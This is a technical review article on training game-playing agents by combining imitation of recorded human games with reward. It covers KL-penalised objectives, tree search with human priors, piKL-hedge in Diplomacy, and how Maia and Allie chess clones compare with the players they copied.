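# Balancing imitation of human players against game reward in game-playing agents

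## Recorded human games and game reward as two training signals

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses its actions in a game using a rule it has learned. Many agents learn that rule from two signals. The first comes from recorded matches between people and trains the agent to act as those people did. The second is reward, a number that the game or the programmer assigns to outcomes, most simply +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The signals agree when the human action is also the winning one. When they conflict, whoever trains the agent has to decide how much weight to give each.

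AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, began by imitating human games, as did AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II agent. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, did not imitate human players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes all three as specialist agents, whose skill is limited to one game, and distinguishes them from newer models that use one set of learned parameters across many games. Most of the evidence on balancing the two signals comes from specialists, probably because a single game with a clear score lets researchers change one signal and measure the effect.

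### Basic terms

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability distribution over actions. OpenAI Five, for instance, draws an action from its policy on every fourth frame of the game, typically from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict recorded players' actions by raising the probability it gives to each action they took. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) experiments with the Maia chess programs, each of which learned this way from about ten million online games between players of similar rating. A policy with no other training is a clone. Its prediction accuracy is the share of held-out human moves that match its most probable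 move. The Maia clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 reaches 53.2 per cent.

Reinforcement learning changes a policy by trial and error, making actions more probable when they lead to more reward than expected. AlphaStar plays a whole match, receives +1, 0 or −1 at the end, and has to learn from that result which of its thousands of actions helped.

In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 per cent of its training games and older versions in the rest. An agent that plays only its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can shift from favouring rock to favouring paper, then scissors, then rock again.

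Search means looking ahead from the current position during a game to improve on the policy's first choice. A Go program might follow fifty lines of play, estimate who is winning at the end of each, and choose the move it explored most often.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions p and q over the same actions, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

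where the sum runs over the actions a. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that in some chess position a clone castles with probability 0.9 and pushes a pawn with probability 0.1, while a reward-trained agent gives each move 0.5. The divergence of the agent from the clone is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Taken in the other order, from clone to agent, it is about 0.37. Researchers do not all use the same order.

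### The games

Eight games recur in this research.

- Chess and Go are board games for two players who both see everything. A chess game lasts about 80 moves with some 35 legal choices at each, a Go game about 150 moves with some 250.
- StarCraft II is a war game that runs in real time, usually one against one. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and sees enemy units only when their own units do.
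- Dota 2 sets two teams of five against each other, with each player controlling one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions for OpenAI Five.
- Minecraft is an open-ended game of gathering materials and building things, so researchers have to set the goal. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, chose a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.
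- NetHack is a single-player dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt. The player must go down, fetch an amulet and climb back out, a feat that according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022) can take people years. A public archive holds over five million recorded games, as *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) notes.
- Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, stress its odd rule: players see everyone's cards except their own. On a limited budget of hints, the team tries to complete five coloured stacks for a maximum of 25 points.
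- Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres, giving their orders simultaneously and relying on one another's support. In the no-press version they may not talk, so they can signal only through their moves.

### Strategy and fine control

StarCraft players divide the game's skills into macro, or strategy, and micro, or fine control. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announcement (January 2019) defines macro as large-scale management of an economy and micro as control of individual units. Reward training affects the two differently. Fine control can improve in small steps, because a unit that retreats a moment sooner survives and helps win the fight.

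An agent learning a new strategy often gets no such gradual increase in reward. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build and control ground units well. If it tries air units, it controls them badly and loses more than before, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that air units can be effective, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps that both builds them and uses them properly, which almost never happens by trial and error. Recorded human games avoid this problem because they include many players who already use air units competently.

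The same difficulty can appear in much simpler tasks. In Minecraft, with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, collecting one log while already facing a tree takes 60 consecutive attack actions. A policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

Training on game reward can also lead an agent to abandon strategies it already knows. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes how plain reinforcement learning concentrates on strategies that are easier to improve. The others fall behind and look less effective, so the agent drops them. The same tendency may explain why AlphaStar got worse when Vinyals and colleagues let it take more actions per minute. They suggest that it may have focused more on refining its fine control than on learning varied strategies.

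### Human play as a means and as a goal

In the air-unit example, the purpose of the human games is to make the agent stronger. They give it a starting point and guide its exploration, but the finished agent does not have to resemble a human player.

In theory, some games can be mastered without human records. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge on an equilibrium, a way of playing that in a balanced game does not lose on average against any opponent. With enough computing power and memory, self-play could solve any finite game of this kind. Human records in chess or StarCraft therefore reduce the computation needed, though in StarCraft, training may not produce a strong agent without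 them.

The guarantee does not hold in cooperative games, even with unlimited computing power. People who cooperate rely on conventions, and theirs are a small subset of those that would work. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since an agent that learned to communicate by self-play from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in Hanabi. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), agents settle on "blue" as the hint for "play your leftmost card". This works very well between copies of the same agent, but a human partner would look for blue cards. More self-play will not correct the habit, because the copies lose no points by it.

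Human-like behaviour can also be a goal in itself, including outside games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play, with a reward for reaching a destination and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. Such a reward does not penalise driving in reverse or on the wrong side. When they also trained the agent to stay close to a policy cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving, the rate of collisions it caused fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. The human traffic in that test replayed recorded trajectories and could not react to the agent, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform among live drivers.

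It can be worth making opponents human-like too. Jacob and colleagues point out that people struggle to understand and learn from superhuman programs whose moves look alien. Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025) went further in *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, building an enemy that copies the player's own style in a simplified version of a Nintendo strategy game. In tests, the enemy imitated players' defence well but their attack poorly.

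The right balance depends on why the agent imitates humans. If imitation is a means to winning, its weight can be reduced as soon as it stops helping the agent win. But if the goal is human-like play, an agent that wins more by abandoning imitation has failed. Bakhtin and colleagues say AlphaStar used human data for exploration and efficient learning rather than for cooperating with people. That is broadly right, but Vinyals and colleagues also wanted the agent to hold up against the strategies that human opponents were likely to try.

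### Two ways to lose skill

A clone is usually weaker than the people it copied. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of points weaker than them on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. There are several plausible reasons why the clone may never have learned the missing skill. The records contain blunders, and imitation trains the clone to predict those as well as the good moves. The clone also chooses a move from the current position without calculating ahead as strong players do. Finally, small errors compound, because each one leads to situations a little less like those in the records.

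Reward training can also erase skill that the clone already had. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, explain this by dividing a game into a near part, which the agent reaches immediately, and a far part, which it reaches only after getting through the near one. In a video game, these could be the first level and the levels after it. The same neural network controls behaviour in both parts, so adjusting it for the near part disrupts what it does in the far part. Training does not correct this damage because the agent is not yet reaching the far part, and by the time it does, the copied skill is gone. In their NetHack experiments, the clone had copied a rule-based program rather than people, but the mechanism does not depend on which it copied.

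Baker and colleagues describe the same problem in Minecraft. Their clone had trained on videos of people smelting iron in furnaces, so it may have had some hidden ability to do it. The agent gets no reward for that ability until it has found wood, stone and ore, and reward training can destroy the ability before then. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that control robots, still treats forgetting as a major difficulty when reward training follows imitation. Researchers also use "forgetting" when a self-play agent can no longer beat its own earlier versions, but that is a separate problem and can occur with no human data.

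The weak clone falls short of the player because some skill is lost in imitation, whereas reward training erases the furnace skill. A common remedy for the second problem is to keep pulling the agent towards the clone during reward training.

The phrase has one other fair use, which is to describe a pull towards human play so strong that it holds back an agent that could do better. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a Hanabi model with an adjustable pull of this kind. Playing with a copy of itself, the model averaged 21.81 points at the strongest setting and 22.66 at the weakest. Even at the strongest setting, it scored well above the plain clone it was pulled towards, which averaged 19.72.

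### Ways to combine the signals

Four methods account for most of the work:

- Initialisation starts reward training from the clone's parameters instead of random ones.
- A penalty for departing from the anchor policy, a frozen clone, subtracts from the agent's reward as the KL divergence between them grows; the penalty weight, λ, sets how much reward a given departure must earn.
- Pseudo-rewards pay the agent for something other than winning, such as following the build order of a sampled human game.
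- Regularised search looks ahead at play time and weighs each move's expected reward against how improbable the anchor policy makes it.

AlphaStar uses the first three together, and its designers call the anchor the supervised policy. AlphaGo used its clone to guide search. The methods differ in when they act. Initialisation happens once, so it gives an agent copied skills but does not preserve them. A penalty applies throughout training, which protects the furnace skill until the agent has a use for it but also penalises good moves that people do not make. Search leaves the trained policy unchanged, so it can add the calculation that a weak clone lacks without any risk of erasing the clone's skills.

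## What the mathematics says about combining imitation with reward

When an agent is trained to imitate human players, its small errors compound, because each one takes it further from the positions in the game records it learned from. The oldest results on imitation learning quantify how much this harms its play.

### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves the standard bound on how much worse a clone can do than the player it imitates. Suppose a game lasts T steps, the agent receives a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step, and the clone departs from the player's action with probability ε, averaged over the positions the player reaches. The clone's total penalty then exceeds the player's by at most T²ε. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates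 this bound and gives a remedy.

The square comes from a pessimistic assumption in the proof. At each of T steps, the clone has roughly an ε chance of making its first mistake, which may lead it into unfamiliar positions. A low error rate on the player's positions doesn't guarantee a low one there, so the proof assumes the maximum cost for every remaining step, and there could be nearly T of them. For a player's 40 moves in a chess game and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 16 times the maximum cost of a single step. If mistakes did not spread, the clone would make 0.4 mistakes on average.

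In some tasks, one error can cause many more. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output in a sequence depends on the one before, so one error makes all the later outputs wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. By their formula, an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps leads to about 29 wrong outputs, rather than the one expected if errors did not carry forward.

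The bound grows with T instead of T² when mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most reward that any single wrong action can lose if the original player takes over straight afterwards. If the clone errs at rate ε on the positions it reaches itself, its total reward falls short of the original player's by at most uTε. The value of u is small if the worst mistake is a StarCraft unit briefly stepping the wrong way, and large if it is giving away a queen in chess, because even the original player cannot win the queen back.

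An expert has to see the positions the clone reaches before the clone can achieve a low error rate on them. Ross and colleagues do this with a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The clone plays, the expert labels each position it reached with the action they would have taken, and the clone trains again on everything collected so far. They tested it with a human expert in the racing game Super Tux Kart and with a planning program as the expert in Super Mario Bros. The method doesn't work with an archive of old matches, since nobody can ask the players what they would have done in positions that never came up.

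### When the length of the game does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the pessimism about cloning comes from counting errors step by step. They consider whole games instead, using the probability that the clone and the player would disagree at least once in a game. The two visit the same positions until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is playing, and the argument does not need to consider how the clone plays in unfamiliar positions. At worst, the clone loses the entire reward in every game with a disagreement, so its average shortfall is at most that reward times the probability of disagreeing.

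Ordinary training keeps this probability low. Clones usually minimise the log loss, the sum of −ln π(a) over the recorded actions, which amounts to choosing the policy under which the recorded games, taken whole, are most probable. For a player who always does the same thing in the same position, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(player) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

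Here J is expected total reward, R is the range of total reward in a game, n is the number of recorded games, and |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned, which stands in for the capacity of its network. T does not appear in the bound. For example, with 10,000 recorded games, a million candidate policies, and a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the clone's chance of winning is within 1.4 percentage points of the player's with 95 per cent confidence, whether the game takes 50 moves or 50,000.

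The result rests on several assumptions, and recorded human games meet some of them better than others. Total reward must stay bounded however long the game is. This holds when the only reward is for winning or losing, but a reward of up to 1 at every step makes R equal to T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the game's length. The clone must also use the same parameters throughout the game. A separate policy for each step would make ln |Π| grow with T, but almost nobody builds clones that way.

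Human players do not always do the same thing in the same position. When they vary, the imitator's shortfall in reward shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of games, so a hundred times as many games cut it to a tenth instead of a hundredth. The shortfall still does not depend on the length of the game if the total reward is bounded.

For human records, the most important assumption is that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the player exactly. Strong players calculate ahead and a clone does not, so probably no setting does this. If even the best available policy errs at some rate per step, the guarantee for the simplest kind of cloning again weakens as games get longer, and Foster and colleagues note that in general it cannot be improved. Measuring the misfit over whole games is stricter and removes the explicit dependence on length. But small misfits on each move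 add up, so the stricter condition is harder to meet in long games.

Their experiments met the assumption by design, since each clone had the same network architecture as the trained program it copied. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task. It did grow with length when the task was to close a string of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings needing a more complex expert. Human play in StarCraft is probably more like the bracket task, because a longer match involves more kinds of decisions as well as more decisions.

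A clone's errors can compound, but a long game does not make this inevitable. Both results compare the clone with the player it copied, and neither shows how to play better than that player. To do that, the agent needs the game's reward.

### Reward minus a penalty

Consider a single decision. Let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor policy gives to action a, and Q(a) the reward that the agent expects after taking it. Jacob and colleagues score a policy π by

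U(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

The first term is expected reward. The second is the penalty weight λ times the KL divergence of the agent from the anchor.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one action to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so every action must offer the same marginal gain. Differentiating U with respect to π(a) gives that gain as

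Q(a) − λ · ln( π(a)/τ(a) ) − λ.

Setting this equal to one constant for all actions, and solving for π(a), gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The penalty is convex in π, so there is no other maximum.

The formula is easier to read as odds. For any two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) · exp( (Q(a) − Q(b))/λ ).

The agent starts from the human odds and multiplies them by e, about 2.7, for each λ of extra reward. This means λ is measured in the same units of reward as Q.

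Suppose people in some position choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the moves are worth 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90, so people rarely choose the best one.

| λ | Human favourite | Second choice | Rare strong move | Expected reward | D(π ‖ τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (the clone) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
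| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 4.20 |

At λ = 1 the agent plays almost exactly like a clone of the human players. Nearly all of the change in its play happens as λ falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The rare move has 0.4 more reward than the favourite, but humans are 70 times less likely to play it. The agent becomes more likely to play the rare move than the favourite once exp(0.4/λ) exceeds 70, which means λ below 0.4/ln 70, or about 0.094.

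The λ at which the strong move overtakes the favourite depends surprisingly little on how rarely people play it, because rarity enters through a logarithm. If people played the strong move only once in a million times, it would still overtake the favourite at a λ of about 0.03. That is only about three times smaller than the λ needed if people played it ten thousand times as often.

If an action's human probability is exactly zero, however, no reward can offset the penalty for choosing it at any positive λ, because giving it any positive probability makes ln(π(a)/τ(a)) infinite. In the solution, the factor τ(a) = 0 makes π(a) zero however large Q(a) is.

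A neural network normally gives every legal action some positive probability, so exact zeros seldom come from the clone itself, but they can come from the program around it. Diplomacy has too many possible orders for a program to compare them all, so Jacob and colleagues sample up to 30 of the clone's most likely actions for each player and search only among those. The search therefore never considers a strong order that nobody would think of, even at λ = 0.

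Over a whole game, the same formula holds at every decision if Q(a) includes future penalties as well as future reward. The penalties accumulate while the result of the match counts once, so the same λ can be mild in one game and severe in another. Suppose an agent's divergence from its anchor is 0.01 per decision and λ is also 0.01. Over 40 moves of chess, the penalty comes to 0.004. Over the 20,000 decisions of a Dota 2 match, it comes to 2, which equals the difference between a win at +1 and a loss at −1.

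### The two directions of the divergence

D(π ‖ τ) averages over the agent's actions, so it penalizes the agent for doing things people don't do, while D(τ ‖ π) averages over human actions and penalizes the agent for not doing things people do.

The reverse penalty also has an exact solution, which Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derive:

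π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is a number slightly or greatly above the highest Q, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the three moves, the two penalties give the human favourite and the rare strong move these probabilities:

| λ | Favourite, D(π ‖ τ) | Rare move, D(π ‖ τ) | Favourite, D(τ ‖ π) | Rare move, D(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
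| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

As λ falls, an agent with the reverse penalty takes up the rare move sooner, because it is penalised only for the probability it takes from the usual moves. It also gives up human moves more slowly. The probability of the humans' favourite move shrinks in proportion to λ, whereas under D(π ‖ τ) it shrinks exponentially in 1/λ and is around 10⁻¹⁶ at λ = 0.01.

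The two divergences also differ on actions that people never take. Under D(τ ‖ π), such an action adds nothing to the penalty, so the agent can choose it if its value is high enough. An agent that must never take some of these actions needs D(π ‖ τ). D(τ ‖ π) is better for an agent that must keep some probability on every move people make, including moves it values less. Jacob and colleagues use D(π ‖ τ) in their algorithm because it is easier to analyse and program, and report that the exact form mattered less in practice than having some reasonable penalty.

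### Why tree search with a human prior behaves like a penalty

AlphaGo and its successors look ahead by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. On each visit to a position, the program picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a at this position, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior policy τ favours, and each move's bonus shrinks as that move gets more visits. The rule's designers worked it out by hand, without any penalised objective in mind.

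Grill and colleagues found one underneath it. Let A be the number of legal moves, and let

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N)

be each move's share of the visits, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. Rewriting the rule in terms of these shares turns it into

Q(a) + λ_N · τ(a)/π̂(a), with λ_N = c · √N / (A + N).

The score the search uses to choose move a is the marginal gain from a in the objective Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ_N · D(τ ‖ π), where π is the search's visit shares and τ is its prior policy. Each visit therefore goes to the move that would raise this objective fastest, and the visit shares gradually approach its optimum. When τ is a clone of human players, the search stays near human play even without an explicit penalty.

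The two papers disagree on the sign of the divergence and the scaling of λ. Grill and colleagues derive a minus sign and a λ_N that falls roughly as 1/√N once visits outnumber legal moves. With 35 legal moves and c = 1, λ_N is 0.083 after 50 visits and 0.034 after 800. Jacob and colleagues summarise the result with a plus sign and a λ that grows as c√N.

As printed, their formula would reward the agent for abandoning human moves, and without limit, since D(τ ‖ π) goes to infinity as any human move's probability goes to zero. It would also make the human prior more influential the longer the program searched. Both look like misprints. They describe a very large c as reproducing the prior and a c near zero as maximising reward alone, which fits the minus sign. Their chess and Go experiments used the ordinary selection rule, so the misprints do not affect them.

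The equivalence is only approximate when the search is short. If the optimum stayed fixed during the search, each move's share of the visits would be within (A − 1)/(A + N) of its optimal value, where A is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. For 35 legal moves, that is a loose bound of 0.40 after 50 visits and 0.04 after 800. Grill and colleagues built a version of the program that uses the exact solution in place of the visit shares, and it reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks. They expected the advantage to be largest when the program makes few visits per move.

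### piKL-hedge

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on what six other players order at the same moment, so there is no fixed Q(a) to put into the formula, and ordinary tree search is unsound. Jacob and colleagues instead added the penalty to Hedge, an older algorithm in which simulated players adjust to one another over many rounds. Their version, piKL-hedge, runs as follows for one turn of the game.

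1. Each player keeps, for every action it could take, the average reward Q(a) that the action would have earned against the other players' choices in the rounds so far.
2. Each player sets its policy for the round to π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ), where κ is a temperature that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by.
3. Each player draws an action from its policy.
4. Each player works out what each of its own actions would have earned against the actions the others drew, and updates its averages.
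5. After the last round, each player's answer is the average of its policies over all the rounds.

Bakhtin and colleagues write the update in this form; the original is the same rule with κ expressed through a learning rate. Players have no rewards to use before the first round, so each starts with a flattened copy of human play. If κ initially equals λ, human probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 become 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. As κ shrinks, the rule approaches τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the solution for a single decision, except that Q now reflects what the other players have learned to do. When λ = 0, the update is plain Hedge.

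Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about the resulting average policy, π̄. Both depend on regret, which is how much better a player would have done, after penalties, by using the best fixed policy in hindsight instead of the policies it used. Total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so regret per round goes to zero.

The first theorem limits how far a player can stray. In the long run

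D(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ D_max / λ,

where D_max is an upper bound on the rewards in the game. The reason is simple. A player who copies the anchor exactly pays no penalty and gives up at most D_max in reward, so it never pays to depart by so much that λ times the divergence exceeds D_max. The theorem holds for any number of players, whether or not their interests conflict. It is also loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, and among the three moves of the earlier example the largest possible divergence is 4.6.

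The second theorem concerns strength, and applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. There the average policies settle into an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than a small amount by switching to something else. That amount is at most λβ, where

β = max ln( 1/τ(a) )

over all the player's actions, and the larger of the two players' values applies. The proof first shows that the policies are an exact equilibrium of the penalised game. A player who switched to action a would then pay a penalty of at most λ · ln(1/τ(a)), so the plain reward gained by switching cannot exceed that.

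Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the rarest human move has probability 0.01. Then β is 4.6, and λ = 0.1 guarantees only that neither player could gain more than 0.46 by switching strategies. A λ of 0.001 lowers this limit to about 0.005. If any action has zero human probability, even a useless one, β is infinite and the guarantee sets no limit.

The second theorem does not cover Diplomacy, the game piKL-hedge was designed for, because Diplomacy has seven players. The evidence for the algorithm there comes from experiments, which found it stronger than the clone it was anchored to. Bakhtin and colleagues later improved the regret analysis. The original proof needed a learning rate below a limit that shrinks as β grows, so one very rare human action could force the learning rate to be tiny. Their proof works for any positive learning rate and gives a useful guarantee even when λ is close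 to zero.

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the factor τ(a) cancels and each player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ), given that everyone else does the same. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed the model in 1995 for players who usually choose better actions but make mistakes. The probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses, and λ measures how error-prone the players are.

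piKL-hedge keeps the idea and replaces the uniform starting point with what people actually tend to do. The difference can be large. With the three moves and λ = 0.1, a uniform anchor puts 0.95 on the rare strong move, and the human anchor puts 0.32 on it. A player in the uniform model overlooks a move only when the move is bad, but real players also overlook good moves that are unfamiliar.

### Fixed and shrinking penalties

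With a fixed λ, the agent permanently falls short of its best play wherever people tend to miss the best action. For a single decision, the shortfall is at most λ · ln(1/τ(a*)), where a* is the best action. In the three-move example with λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.46. The actual shortfall is 0.26, because the agent's expected reward is 0.64 and the best available is 0.90. At λ = 0.05, the actual shortfall drops to 0.02.

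Jacob and colleagues show the same drawback in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which two players each divide ten coins among three fields and win the fields where they put more. Raising λ moves the policy closer to its anchor and lets an opponent who knows the policy exploit it more. A fixed λ does no harm only where people already favour the best action.

In principle, shrinking λ removes the shortfall. Tree search shrinks it within each search, since λ_N falls as the number of visits grows. Early on, a move's estimated value is based on only a handful of lines, so what people usually play is the better guide. After thousands of visits, the estimates are more reliable.

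The penalty can also shrink during training for similar reasons, but this carries a different risk. If λ drops before the Minecraft agent has any use for its copied furnace skill, training can erase the skill. It therefore makes sense to lower λ after the agent has begun to earn reward from what it copied, and a schedule based only on training steps does not account for this.

The penalty can also shrink without any change to λ. Grill and colleagues describe a family of reinforcement-learning methods that penalise divergence from the agent's own previous policy, to keep each update small. Suppose an agent starts as a clone of human players and updates this way with the values Q held fixed. After k updates, its policy is proportional to τ(a) · exp(kQ(a)/λ), which is the policy it would have reached in one step from the human anchor with a weight of λ/k. In the three-move example with λ = 1,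 the rare move overtakes the favourite at the eleventh update. A moving anchor slows the agent's departure from human play but does not limit it, so only a frozen anchor can serve the purpose AlphaStar's designers had for theirs.

For an agent that must cooperate with people, λ should not go to zero. At λ = 0 the solution depends only on Q, so human conventions survive only if Q happens to favour them, and self-play among copies whose λ has also shrunk does not ensure that it will. Bakhtin and colleagues deal with this by using separate weights for the agent and the other players. Their agent plays a low λ itself but assumes that the others have a range of λ values, some of them high.

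### What the theory leaves out

In practice, the anchor τ in these formulas is a neural network's imitation of people. If people play a move one time in ten but the clone gives it a probability of 0.01, the penalty holds the agent to the clone's mistake. These mistakes are most likely in positions unlike those in the records, where the clone had no training data. A reward-trained agent reaches such positions when it discovers something new, and there the penalty may pull it towards behaviour that is neither human nor good. None of the theorems measures how far the anchor is from real players' behaviour.

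The theorems hold for any positive λ and don't determine which value to use. The right value depends on the number of decisions in a game and on the reward scale. If every reward doubles, λ must also double to keep the policy the same. In practice, researchers try several values and keep the one whose agent plays best or most like people.

The values Q(a) are estimates too. An error of size d in the estimated difference in value between two actions multiplies their odds by exp(d/λ). An error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 at λ = 1 and by 7.4 at λ = 0.05. Suppose the rare move in the example is worth 0.40 but the agent's network estimates it at 0.90. At λ = 0.05 the agent plays it 95 per cent of the time and earns 0.41 on average, against 0.51 for the plain clone. At λ = 1 it earns almost as much as the clone. A large penalty therefore protects the agent from errors in its own estimates.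 The second theorem does not capture this benefit because it assumes the rewards are known.

In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, human play also influences the value estimates. The value network was trained on human games, so the program judges an order partly by how people fared in positions like the one it leads to.

The one-step solution treats each situation separately, as if the policy were a table with a row for each position and changing one row left the others alone. A neural network instead shares parameters across positions. Foster and colleagues rely on this sharing to show that a clone can learn a long game from a modest number of records. But it also lets reward training erase a copied skill while the agent is practising something else, as Wołczyk and colleagues describe. The one-step solution doesn't capture this forgetting, because in it an agent loses a human skill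 only where the reward favours doing something else.

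## How copies of human players compare with the people they copied

The theorems assume an anchor policy and do not establish how closely a clone resembles real players. Researchers test this by measuring a clone's prediction accuracy on held-out games and its playing strength.

### What prediction accuracy and playing strength miss

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced the Maia chess clones, and the accuracy test that later chess studies adapted, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They sorted games from the website Lichess into bins 100 rating points wide and trained nine clones, one for each bin from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating is about 1525, and one player in ten is above 2000. For each bin, they set aside 10,000 games, or roughly 500,000 positions, for testing. They dropped the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart,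 and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, which may be close to random. The clone predicts a move for each remaining position without looking ahead.

Each Maia best predicted the moves of players near the rating it had trained on. In contrast, when McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, at 15 different search depths, the deeper versions generally predicted human moves better, even those of fairly weak players. A shallow search makes an engine lose more often, but not in the way a beginner does, so a program can match a person's rating while making quite different decisions.

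Accuracy counts every position equally, although one position can decide a game. A clone that matches a strong player's quiet moves but leaves its queen undefended once a game will have only slightly lower accuracy, but it will lose most of its games. Accuracy is also measured only on positions that people reached, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar ones that a clone's own errors lead to. No program could score 100 per cent, because people choose different moves in the same position.

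A clone's accuracy depends only on its most probable move, but its strength also depends on how the program uses the clone's probabilities to choose a move. At temperature 1, the program draws a move at random using those probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and near zero the program almost always plays the most probable one. A clone therefore has the same accuracy at every temperature but can play far better at some than at others. Log loss is a useful second check because it reflects the clone's probabilities, not just its top choice.

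### Clones of strong players fall short

The strongest Maia learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. Jacob and colleagues judged from the Lichess ratings of the public Maia accounts that it plays clearly below that level in all but the fastest games, even at low temperature. The exception for the fastest games fits the idea that clones lack calculation, since people with about a minute for the whole game can't calculate much either. The differences in strength between successive Maias are also much smaller than those between the groups of players they copied. In Go, clones of top players had reached only mid-expert level on online servers.

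In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested clones in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 Lichess players. Their clone, Allie, learned from 91 million games and takes both players' ratings as input, so it could be set to play at its opponent's level. Against opponents rated above 2400, Allie scored 11.1 per cent and Maia scored 12.5 per cent. The strongest Maia was only meant to play like someone rated 1900, so Allie's result is better evidence that clones play worse than the people they copy. Against players rated 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136.

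The same study found both clones roughly even with players below 2100, which is hard to reconcile with Jacob and colleagues' estimate that the strongest Maia is hundreds of points too weak. The two results come from different opponents and time limits, which may account for some of the disagreement. The shortfall in strength is well established at 2400 and above, but less so around 1900.

### Clones of weak players can beat them

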